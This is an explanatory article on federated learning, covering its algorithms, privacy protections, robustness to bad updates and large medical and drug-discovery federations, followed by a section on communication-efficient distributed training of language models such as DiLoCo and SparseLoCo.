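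Rare diseases show why federated learning is needed. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, affects about 3 people in 100,000, so a single hospital cannot collect a large and varied set of scans, as Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) point out in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. Common diseases increasingly pose the same problem. Doctors now divide cancers by genetic profile, and *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, argues that all cancers are in effect becoming rare, with small groups of similar patients scattered over many countries. Kryś and colleagues think federated learning could also help states cooperate on AI while each keeps control of its own data, because the records never cross a border.

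Google researchers designed the standard method for phones, which hold typed messages and photographs that users would not want in a data centre (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*). Researchers call this setting "cross-device". In the "cross-silo" setting, a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, each hold a large store of records. The mathematics is the same in both, but cross-silo organisations have to negotiate with one another, whereas a technology company can run a network of phones by itself.

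### Federated averaging, step by step

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to the parties taking part.
2. Each party trains its copy on its own records, usually making several passes through them.
3. Each party sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to parties with more records, and the result becomes the model for the next round.

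In symbols, the averaging step is

w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k(t+1)

w_k(t+1) stands for party k's parameters after local training, n_k for the number of records it holds, and n for the total held by all parties in that round. If a hospital with 3,000 records ends the round with a parameter at 0.8, and another with 1,000 records has the same parameter at 0.4, the new shared value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

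Federated averaging starts all the parties from the same model in every round, and it relies on this for the averaged model to work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model, but when they started from the same parameters, the average did much better on the full dataset than either network alone.

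The parties could also send their results back after a single training step. That would be equivalent to ordinary training on the combined data, but it would take many more rounds, and sending a model over a slow connection takes far longer than a training step on a phone. In a simulation with the digit images shuffled among 100 phones, the one-step version needed 626 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy, while federated averaging with 20 passes through the local data per round needed 18. DiLoCo, a method for training one model in distant data centres, builds on the same idea of doing more local training between exchanges.

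### When the parties' data differ

Training is easier when the images are shuffled, because every phone has a similar mixture of digits. McMahan and colleagues also sorted the images so that most phones had only two digits. With the same settings, training then took 173 rounds instead of 18. With some other settings, federated averaging took more rounds than the one-step version, in one case 1,000 compared with 483.

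A model with a single parameter, w, shows what goes wrong. Suppose party A's loss is (w − 2)² and party B's is 4(w − 6)², and they have equal amounts of data. If each trains until its own loss stops falling, A reaches w = 2 and B reaches w = 6, and the server averages these to 4. But their combined loss is lowest at w = 5.2, because B's loss rises four times as steeply as A's when w moves away from its best value. The average loss is 10 at w = 4 but only 6.4 at w = 5.2. More rounds do not help, because A and B return to 2 and 6 every time.

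The error grows with the amount of local training. The table shows where the shared parameter settles if each party takes steps of 0.1 times the slope of its own loss.

| Local steps in each round | Value at which w settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 4.39 |
| Until each party reaches its own best value | 4.00 |

Long local training reduces communication but moves the model towards the wrong answer. If A and B had the same best value, the number of local steps would not affect where they ended up.

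Real data are not always this difficult to train on. McMahan and colleagues trained a model on Shakespeare's plays, treating each speaking role as a separate party, and it reached its target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they shuffled the lines. They suspect that a few roles with very long parts made local training unusually effective. On the same plays, though, a very large number of local passes made the model stop improving or get worse.

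The simplest remedy is to do less local training in each round, especially towards the end, although this requires more rounds. FedProx, a well-known variant, adds a penalty to each party's loss for moving away from the model that the server sent out. In the example, a penalty of 4 times the squared distance moves the final value from 4 to about 4.86, which is closer to 5.2 but still wrong. Training is also slower, because the model now covers only about a third of the remaining distance in each round.

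SCAFFOLD, another variant, corrects the direction of each step. Each party estimates how the slope of its own loss differs from the average slope across all parties, and subtracts the difference as it trains. At 5.2, A's loss pulls w down exactly as hard as B's pulls it up, so the corrections cancel both pulls and the model stays there. But the parties send roughly twice as much in each round and must store their corrections between rounds, which is easier for hospitals than for phones that take part only once.

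A federation can also let each party adapt the shared model to its own records, instead of having everyone use the same model. This suits a hospital with unusual patients and enough data to adapt the model to them. It helps a very small hospital less, and a hospital outside the federation would not know which version to use.

People who run federations seldom talk about algorithms like these. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federations in healthcare, finance and research. Few worried about how dissimilar data from different organisations would affect the model, and those who did mostly suggested adding more varied data or adjusting the training settings. Several were still dealing with more basic differences, such as one organisation calling a field "address"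 and another calling it "location". It is also hard to prove outside a simulation that dissimilar data caused a disappointing result, so the people running a project may never learn whether SCAFFOLD would have helped.

### What an update can reveal

Keeping records in place removes the risk of copying them all to one central store, but the updates can still reveal information about them. For example, a hospital might train a model for one step on one patient, where the model predicts a number as w × x + b from a single measurement x. The change in b is proportional to the prediction error, and the change in w is proportional to the error multiplied by x. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the change in w by the change in b and recover the patient's measurement exactly.

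Text can leak in a similar way. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple model with a separate input for each word, an update changes only the parameters for words the user typed, so it reveals which words those were. Large image models trained on many records at once are harder to attack because the update mixes everyone's contributions, but they are still not safe. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, took seriously the risk that someone could rebuild a patient's X-ray from an update. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) states that federated learning is not private by default.

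### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing any individual update. Each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, which one party adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 10. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11. A sends 3 + 20 + 7 = 30, B sends 5 − 20 + 11 = −4, and C sends 10 − 7 − 11 = −8. The server adds these and gets 18, the correct total, though the number from each hospital looks meaningless. To weight the average by number of records, each hospital multiplies its update by its record count before hiding it. Working systems also need a way to remove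 leftover random numbers when a party loses its connection during a round.

Secure aggregation has almost no effect on accuracy, because the total is the same apart from rounding. It requires extra computation and messages, and it makes the software harder to debug. At least one large industrial project has used it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes how the platform of MELLODDY, a consortium of ten drug companies, combined the partners' updates cryptographically after every training step.

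Secure aggregation gives weak protection in a small federation. With only two members, each can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's. Secure aggregation also doesn't protect data that the finished model has memorised, and every member receives that model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from the result, however clever the attack. It requires that adding or removing a record barely changes the probability of any outcome. For every set S of possible results,

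P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record) + δ

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 11 percent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the first bound fails.

The organisers shrink any contribution above a fixed size, so that no record can have much influence, and then add enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. The noise makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends heavily on how many contributors share the noise.

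Suppose the organisers want to hide whether a whole party took part. They limit each update to a length of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter in the summed updates. In a model with a million parameters, an update of length 1 changes a typical parameter by about 0.001. With 20 hospitals, the noise in each averaged parameter is 0.05, fifty times as large as that change. With 100,000 phones, it is 0.00001, a hundredth of the change. Some of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but each round also weakens the privacy guarantee.

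For this reason, a federation of hospitals will usually do better to protect individual patients than to protect whole hospitals. Differential privacy puts the smallest members at the greatest disadvantage, because a hospital with 24 patients has far fewer people to spread the noise over than one with 3,000. One researcher told Kuo and colleagues that confidence in a system would come mainly from testing it in different scenarios, with different values of ε and limits on contribution size.

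Dayan and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which hospitals shared only 25 percent of the changes to the model's parameters, and found that the model did about as well. Sharing less gives an attacker less information, but on its own it provides no bound like the one above, because the shared quarter may still reveal information about a patient.

### Corrupted updates

A party can also damage the model, by accident or on purpose. Suppose nine parties send an update of 1 and a tenth sends 1,001. The average is 101, but it would have been 1 without the tenth party. In federated averaging, a party can also gain influence by exaggerating its number of records, because the server usually cannot check that number.

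The server can guard against harmful updates by capping their size, discarding the most extreme ones, or taking the median, which in this example is 1. But an honest hospital with unusual patients also sends unusual updates, so a rule that discards extremes may exclude a children's hospital whose data the federation most needs.

Secure aggregation makes checking even harder. A server that sees only the total of 1,010 cannot tell whether one party sent 1,001 or all ten sent 101, and it cannot compute a median. Each party can use cryptography to prove that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update. Such a proof would block the 1,001, but it would not catch a small, carefully chosen error or show whether a party labelled its data correctly.

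Honest mistakes are the more common danger. In the brain-tumour federation that Pati and colleagues describe, one hospital, Site 48, had outlined tumours wrongly in its training scans. The organisers could spot such errors during training only when they were bad enough to lower the whole federation's score. They found subtler ones afterwards by looking for hospitals where the shared model scored unusually badly. Site 48's mistakes did not noticeably harm the shared model, which suggests that a federation of 71 members can tolerate a careless one. It does not show that the federation could tolerate a hostile member, who could also report false scores.

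Most working federations deal with this through trust and contracts. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed worked within established relationships governed by legal agreements, and in every deployment a single trusted body coordinated the work. A contract doesn't block a bad update, but it lets the other members sue whoever sent it. Some interviewees thought these arrangements made differential privacy and advanced encryption unnecessary for their purposes. That may be reasonable for five hospitals that know each other, but much less so for a federation open to strangers.

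### Three large federations

Pati and colleagues used scans from 6,314 glioblastoma patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model had to outline three regions: the part of the tumour that lights up on a contrast scan, the tumour core that a surgeon would remove, and the whole affected area. Expert clinicians at each site had outlined the same regions by hand. The sites ran the same software to even out differences between scanners.

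The team started with a public model trained on 231 cases, then trained one on 2,471 cases from 35 sites and a final one on data from all 71 sites. They measured overlap with the experts' outlines on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public model averaged 0.66. On cases that the hospitals had held back from training, the final model scored higher than the public model by 27 percent for the contrast-enhancing region, 33 percent for the core and 16 percent for the whole tumour. (The paper's abstract gives 23 percent for the whole tumour.) At six hospitals that took no part in training, the gains were 15, 27 and 16 percent, respectively.

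Nearly all of the improvement came early. Going from 2,471 cases to 6,314 made no statistically significant difference on the outside scans the team used to compare the stages. The four largest sites also each trained a model alone, and their combined predictions were not significantly worse than the federation's. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites benefit from collaboration. Their results show that a few hundred public cases are too few, but also suggest that four big cancer centres could have come close to the federation's result without the other 67 sites.

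During the COVID-19 pandemic, Dayan and colleagues trained a model called EXAM across 20 institutions on four continents. EXAM used a chest X-ray and 19 items from a patient's record to predict how much oxygen the patient would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department. The team did not carefully standardise the data beforehand.

They judged EXAM by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Models that each institution trained alone averaged 0.795 on that institution's own patients and 0.667 across all institutions' patients, while EXAM averaged 0.920. It also did well at three Massachusetts hospitals that had contributed no data. At the largest of these, it identified 95 percent of the patients who would die or need a ventilator within a day, and correctly ruled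 out those outcomes for 88 percent of the others.

According to the supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, the largest institution had 2,994 cases and the smallest had 24. The top three supplied more than half of the 16,148 total. A model trained on 24 patients is bound to be poor, so part of the average gain comes from institutions whose own models were very weak. These institutions also had tiny test sets, so their individual scores are unreliable. Nvidia, which sells the chips and software for this kind of work, organised the study.

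In the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. The training data were more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements on over 21 million molecules. The companies shared part of the model, and each kept its own final layers for its own tests. All ten got better predictions, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), with the largest gains in predicting safety and how the body processes a drug.

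The average gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that they closed 4 percent of the gap to a perfect score for yes-or-no predictions and 2 percent for numerical ones. A company whose model scored 0.70 out of 1 would have reached about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models could make a confident prediction grew more, by a median of 12 percent.

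The benefits were also uneven. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, on the project: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Companies that put in little got more. This is good for widening access, but it gives the biggest owners of data a reason not to take part.

### How much accuracy federation costs

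None of these three projects shows how well a model would have done with all the data in one place, because the owners would not have allowed the data to be pooled. Other researchers have made that comparison many times on data they could pool. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 160 medical studies containing 8,149 comparisons. Most of the decentralized models used federated learning, and the rest used related methods such as swarm learning, in which the parties exchange updates without a central server.

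Pooled models had higher accuracy than federated models in 78 percent of comparisons, but higher AUC in only 51 percent. This is probably because accuracy depends on the threshold a model uses to separate ill patients from healthy ones, while AUC depends only on how it ranks patients. Federated models seem to rank patients about as well but set the threshold less well, which a hospital can partly correct by adjusting the threshold on its own patients. When both kinds of model scored at least 0.80, which Diniz and colleagues took as the minimum for clinical use, pooling typically added 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. In up to 18 percent of comparisons, however, only the pooled model reached that minimum.

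The decentralised models were more accurate than models trained at a single site 83 percent of the time. This is usually the relevant comparison, because a hospital that cannot lawfully pool its records has to choose between joining a federation and working alone.

The review covers research only up to March 2024, and it probably makes federated learning look better than it is in practice. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) notes that most medical studies simulate a federation, typically by splitting a dataset that one laboratory already holds. These simulations leave out problems that arise with real hospitals, such as mislabeled scans or a hospital withdrawing over a legal dispute. Diniz and colleagues also ask researchers to report privacy and performance together in a standard way, so their 0.7 to 1.5 points should not be taken as the performance lost with strong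 differential privacy.

Federated learning can also make some members' models worse even when the average improves. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals across Brazil. Compared with each hospital training alone, federated learning raised AUC by an average of about 0.06 for a small neural network and 0.05 for a method that combines decision trees, but only 0.002 for a simple statistical model. The gains were clearest at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. For most hospitals the uncertainty range for the gain included zero, and one hospital's AUC fell by 0.088 with the neural network.

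The largest gain, 0.37, was at the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients. But the researchers kept only a fifth of each hospital's patients for testing, about 17 people in this case, so the true gain there could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.63. Each hospital therefore needs to test the shared model on its own patients before using it, but the small hospitals that could benefit most have the fewest patients to test it on.

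### Getting past the pilot

Kuo and colleagues compared their interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers concentrate on reducing communication and handling data that differ between organizations, while the interviewees talked about persuading managers, satisfying several legal teams at once and making records usable. One said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. Another said a project had failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. The sample was only 21 people, and those who agree to an hour-long interview about a technology are likely to care about it, but their complaints match what builders of medical systems report.

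Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, argue that most medical projects stop after a demonstration because each new collaboration has to set up security and approvals from scratch. Their open-source platform, FLIP, lets hospitals install the system once and reuse it. A researcher writes one database query to select patients and uploads the training code. A committee at each site decides whether to join that project. Each site's computer fetches approved work from the central hub, so the hospital does not have to open its network to incoming connections.

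They tested FLIP between the United Kingdom and Thailand on artificial chest X-rays. The test shows that the software works across two continents and two legal systems. But it involved no real patients, so it did not need an ethics review, which is one of the slowest parts of a real project. During the test, staff at the central hub could record approvals on a site's behalf. A later version allows only people authorised by the site to do this.

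FLIP's developers also report that a mistake in preparing images once fed X-rays to a model sideways, which lowered every score without producing an error message. Somebody in an ordinary project would probably have looked at the images, but in a federation the person who writes the code often can't see them. FLIP therefore now tests image preparation automatically whenever the code changes.

Garcia-Dias and colleagues point to two larger medical networks. CODA connects nine hospitals in Québec with records of over a million patients, and a German network has installed its software at all 38 university clinics. But they cite detailed results of real federated training at only six of the German clinics, which suggests that installing a platform is easier than getting its members to train a model together.

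Drug companies have continued this kind of work since MELLODDY, with more control over who joins. Amsen reports that Eli Lilly lets other companies use its prediction models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return trains the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and about 50 had joined by April 2026. Five companies are running a separate pilot on antibodies and similar drugs. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggests that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. That would be much better for a small laboratory, since anyone could use the data without passing an interview. This approach works for data on molecules, but patient data can't be published in the same way because patients have a right to privacy.

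### Fine-tuning language models together

Federated learning began with small language models. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor with about five million parameters on public posts by more than 500,000 authors, treating each author as a separate phone. Federated averaging took 35 rounds to reach the accuracy that the one-step version reached in 820. Modern language models are thousands of times larger, so it makes more sense for a federation to fine-tune an existing open-weight model.

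Sending all the parameters of such a model back and forth would still be slow. Most proposals therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For example, a block of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains almost 17 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to this block as the product of two thin blocks, B and A. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original.

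Averaging then introduces a new error. Suppose each block is a single number, and a hospital's change is B times A. One hospital has B = 1 and A = 4, so its change is 4. Another has B = 3 and A = 2, so its change is 6. The average change is 5, but if the server averages the B's and the A's separately, it gets 2 and 3, whose product is 6. The server can avoid this error by having every hospital use the same fixed A and train only B, which makes the change less flexible, or by combining the full products, which means sending larger updates afterwards.

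LoRA does not make the updates safe to publish, and a language model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text word for word. A federation that fine-tunes on doctors' notes therefore needs differential privacy, or tight control over who can use the resulting model, at least as much as one that trains on scans.

There is much less evidence from working federations here than for medical images. In one of the closest real projects, Amsen reports, several drug companies plan to train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them, on their confidential structures without revealing them to each other. The improved tool will be available to everyone, including laboratories with no data to contribute. In FlexOlmo, data owners train separate parts of a language model, which avoids repeated averaging.

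### What a poor institution gains

A small hospital that joins a federation gets a model trained on data from far more patients than the hospital will treat. In Brazil and in the EXAM study, the smallest members had the most to gain. A small hospital may not have to join, because Pati and colleagues published their final model for anyone to download. Membership matters most to a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those of other hospitals.

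Even when a small institution joins a federation, it has little influence on the model. Under the averaging formula, the smallest EXAM institution would have a weight of 24 in 16,148, or about 0.15 percent. A small institution may also have little say in the federation's decisions. One of the platform operators Kuo and colleagues interviewed described an "inner circle" of experienced members who lead and an outer circle who are happy to take part. Some federations respond to complaints about free riders by requiring members to contribute similar amounts of data, which shuts out the institutions that need help most.

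Each member of a federation also has to supply its own computing power. For X-rays this need not be expensive. The British site in the FLIP test used a desktop computer with a gaming-grade GPU, and the Thai site used a single Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. Language models need more. LoRA shrinks the updates, but each member still has to run the whole model, and the parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model take up about 20 gigabytes at the usual precision before training starts. A hospital whose records may not leave the building cannot train on them with an allocation on a national supercomputer, so it has to buy a suitable machine and employ someone who can keep it running.

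## How one model can be trained on computers far apart

Unlike hospitals, groups that train a model on public text can copy their data anywhere. They spread the work over many sites because no member has enough chips, and their main obstacle is the slow connection between sites. Chips in a data centre exchange hundreds of gigabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, several thousand times less.

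### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

The usual way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each node holds a full copy of the model, and all the copies start out identical. Every training step then has four parts:

1. Each node takes a different share of a batch of text.
2. It computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on its share.
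3. The nodes exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each node applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

No node can start the next step until the exchange is finished. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, lists three assumptions behind this method: fast connections in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. None of these assumptions holds for volunteers' computers.

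The slow connections do the most damage, as Epoch AI shows with some arithmetic. Suppose a group is willing to spend ten minutes on each exchange. Half of that time goes on sending and half on receiving, and a gradient normally uses 32 bits per parameter. The largest model the group can train has

60 million bits per second × 600 seconds ÷ 2 ÷ 32 ≈ 560 million parameters,

which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. Even then, a run of 100,000 steps would spend almost two years on exchanges alone.

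For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange at this speed would take about eight days. Its training took roughly 235,000 updates, so the exchanges would take about 5,000 years. A gigabit connection would cut this to about 300 years. Even with faster home internet, the nodes would have to exchange far less data.

### Many steps between exchanges

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, adapted federated averaging to language models. Each node trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. These steps use an "inner optimiser", AdamW, which is standard for language models and adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent gradients.

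The nodes then work out how far their parameters have moved since the last exchange. An "outer optimiser" treats the average move as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model:

Δ = average over all nodes of (θ_old − θ_node)

m_new = β × m_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ + β × m_new)

Here θ is the parameters, α is the step size, and m is the momentum, a running total of past moves that fades at a rate set by β. With β = 0 and α = 1, this is plain federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues got the best results with β = 0.9 and α = 0.7.

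Momentum speeds up changes that continue in the same direction from round to round. If the nodes move a parameter by 1 in the same direction every round, the first outer step is 1.33 and later ones approach 7. If they alternate between moving it forward by 1 and back by 1, the outer steps also alternate in direction, settle at a size of about 1, and cancel out.

In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, and lower is better. Ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of text, with an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

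However, another comparison in the same experiment shows that DiLoCo saves time but uses computation less efficiently than it could. When the team instead ran eight times as many ordinary steps one after another, with the same total computation, perplexity fell to 14.72, but training took eight times as long.

The method also worked well with unreliable nodes. When the team randomly discarded half of the updates, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent. Adding or removing nodes partway through training made little difference as long as the total computation stayed the same. But the benefit of extra nodes diminished after eight, and the largest model had only 400 million parameters.

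### What each extra copy costs

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect on loss in larger models. For each model size, they used the same number of training tokens regardless of how many copies trained in parallel. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best settings in every case. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

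| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With a single copy of the model, this method does better than ordinary training because the outer momentum helps even when there are no other copies to exchange updates with. Each additional copy makes the result worse, though less so in larger models.

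These small percentages matter because ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. From these results, Epoch AI infers that going from one node to eight raises the loss about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. The factor depends on the size of the model. Based on how fast loss falls with compute in Charles and colleagues' own runs, it is about 2.2 for the smallest model and 1.3 for the 2.4-billion-parameter one.

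If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it extrapolates from a trend measured on at most eight copies. The penalty also may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four copies, it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, although the team predicted the larger model's settings instead of searching for them.

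DiLoCo alone still needs more bandwidth than a typical home connection provides. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a 10-billion-parameter model needed a link of about 105 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy half the time. Exchanging updates every 300 steps reduced this to 0.5 gigabits a second, which is still eight times the typical home upload speed, so the updates also have to be smaller.

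### Exchanging one part at a time

In DiLoCo, the connection is idle for most of a round, and then every node waits while the whole model crosses the connection at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into groups of three layers and exchanges the groups in rotation. Each group still trains for 100 steps between its exchanges. For a 24-layer model, this cuts the peak load on the connection to an eighth.

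The nodes also keep training while a group of layers is in transit. By the time the merged version arrives, the local copy has changed, so the node blends the two, for instance by averaging them. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. Finally, each number in a message takes 4 bits instead of 32, enough for only its sign and a rough power of two. The nodes still calculate at full precision, and the shorter messages did not measurably harm the model.

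In training a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, the ordinary method exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data and the streaming version exchanged 11, a 400-fold reduction. Both reached a loss of 2.45. The team estimates that over a link of one gigabit a second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run under nine hours. But these runs used only two nodes, the number at which DiLoCo loses the least performance.

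Every form of DiLoCo takes extra memory. In ordinary training, a node stores each parameter and two more numbers that AdamW uses to update it. DiLoCo adds the last shared version of the model and the outer momentum, making five numbers per parameter instead of three. At 32 bits per number, a 10-billion-parameter model takes 200 gigabytes instead of 120. The streaming version can keep most of the extra numbers in the computer's ordinary memory, because it needs them for only one group of layers at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the GPUs would then hold only about 2 percent more than in ordinary training.

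### Sending only the largest changes

A node can also leave most of its changes out of a message. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, present a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes, rounds them coarsely, and saves the rest for later. Researchers call this saving "error feedback". After its local steps, node r has a change Δ_r, calculated as in DiLoCo, and a store e_r of changes it has not yet sent. It then does the following:

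e_r ← β × e_r + Δ_r

s_r ← Q(Top-k(e_r))

e_r ← e_r − s_r

θ ← θ − α × (average of s_r over all nodes)

The first line shrinks the old contents of the store slightly (β is 0.95), then adds the new change. Top-k picks the k entries with the largest absolute values, and Q rounds them to give the message s_r. The third line removes from the store what the node has sent, and the last line updates the shared model.

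Suppose a model has three parameters, each node may send one value per round, and a node's changes are 5, 3 and 1 in every round. In the first round, the node sends the 5 and stores the 3 and the 1. In the second round, it multiplies the stored values by 0.95 and adds the new changes. This gives 5, 5.85 (0.95 × 3 + 3) and 1.95, so it sends the second value. Small but steady changes to a parameter therefore build up in the store and are eventually sent.

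The settings in Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, a report on a run that used SparseLoCo over the internet, show how much this saves. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each block. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. The message for one block is therefore

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

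compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for the full set of changes, a factor of 146. Six-sevenths of the message consists of positions. A cleverer code could in theory reduce each position to about 7.4 bits, but the team found that encoding this way took too long.

The 146-fold saving is relative to full 32-bit numbers. Compared with DiLoCo using 8-bit numbers, the saving is 37-fold. But these nodes exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training would have.

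Each node also has to download every other node's message, so the amount it downloads grows with the number of nodes. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one compressed message is about 2 gigabytes, so a node in a group of 20 has to download about 37 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange followed 20 minutes of training and took 70 seconds on average, with downloads capped at 500 megabits a second. At that speed, 37 gigabytes would take ten minutes. The reported time would fit a cap of 500 megabytes a second, which is eight times faster, so it may not show what an ordinary connection can do.

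*SPICE* (2026) offers a way to limit the downloads by having each node exchange changes directly with only some of the others. When connections were slow, sending fewer values to more neighbours worked better than sending more values to fewer neighbours.

### What compression costs

Earlier attempts to drop most of the values had failed. In the streaming experiments of 2025, sending 4-bit numbers did no harm, but setting some values to zero made the model clearly worse. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that outer momentum was the cause, because it keeps repeating large changes a node has already sent. They removed momentum and found that the store of unsent changes had much the same effect. In their tests on a 512-million-parameter model, removing momentum raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 with eight nodes and an exchange every 15 steps, compared with 2.69 for ordinary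 training.

The gap widens with more nodes and longer intervals. The next table shows the final loss for a model of the same size when nodes exchange updates every 50 steps.

| Method | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 6.25% of values | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% of values | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

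With 32 nodes, the better SparseLoCo setting has a loss 7 percent higher than that of ordinary training. By the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, closing that gap would take roughly four times the compute. But this is a hard case because the model is small and there are few exchanges. In a test with two billion parameters and 16 nodes, the loss was 2.36 with SparseLoCo and 2.34 with ordinary training, a gap that would take only about a fifth more compute to close.

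The 146-fold compression, which sends 64 of every 4,096 values, corresponds to the bottom row of the table. At that setting, SparseLoCo does worse than DiLoCo when exchanges are 50 steps apart, but slightly better when they are 15 steps apart. The 72-billion-parameter run exchanged updates every 30 steps and used a model 140 times as large, so neither result gives a reliable estimate of how much compression affected its performance. Sarfi and colleagues say it would be too expensive to train a model of that size both with and without compression, and nobody has done so.

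### Splitting the model between nodes

All these methods require every node to hold a full copy of the model. Even ordinary training takes 12 bytes of memory per parameter, so a gaming-grade GPU with 24 gigabytes can train at most two billion parameters, and in practice fewer. The 72-billion-parameter run excluded nearly every volunteer because each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia's data-centre chips from the generation after the H100.

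In model parallelism, each node holds only part of the model. SWARM, a system that Max Ryabinin and colleagues described in 2023, gives each node a few consecutive layers. A node processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to a node with the next layers. In the second half of the training step, gradients travel back the same way. Larger models suit this method better, as Epoch AI explains. When the layers become twice as wide, the nodes have twice as much data to send but about four times as much computation to do, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

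The activations are still far too large for a home connection. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, where each token has 4,096 activations. For a text of 4,096 tokens, at 32 bits per number, the activations take up 67 megabytes. Passing them from one node to the next takes about five seconds over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and getting through all 32 layers takes almost three minutes if each is on a different node. Training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes.

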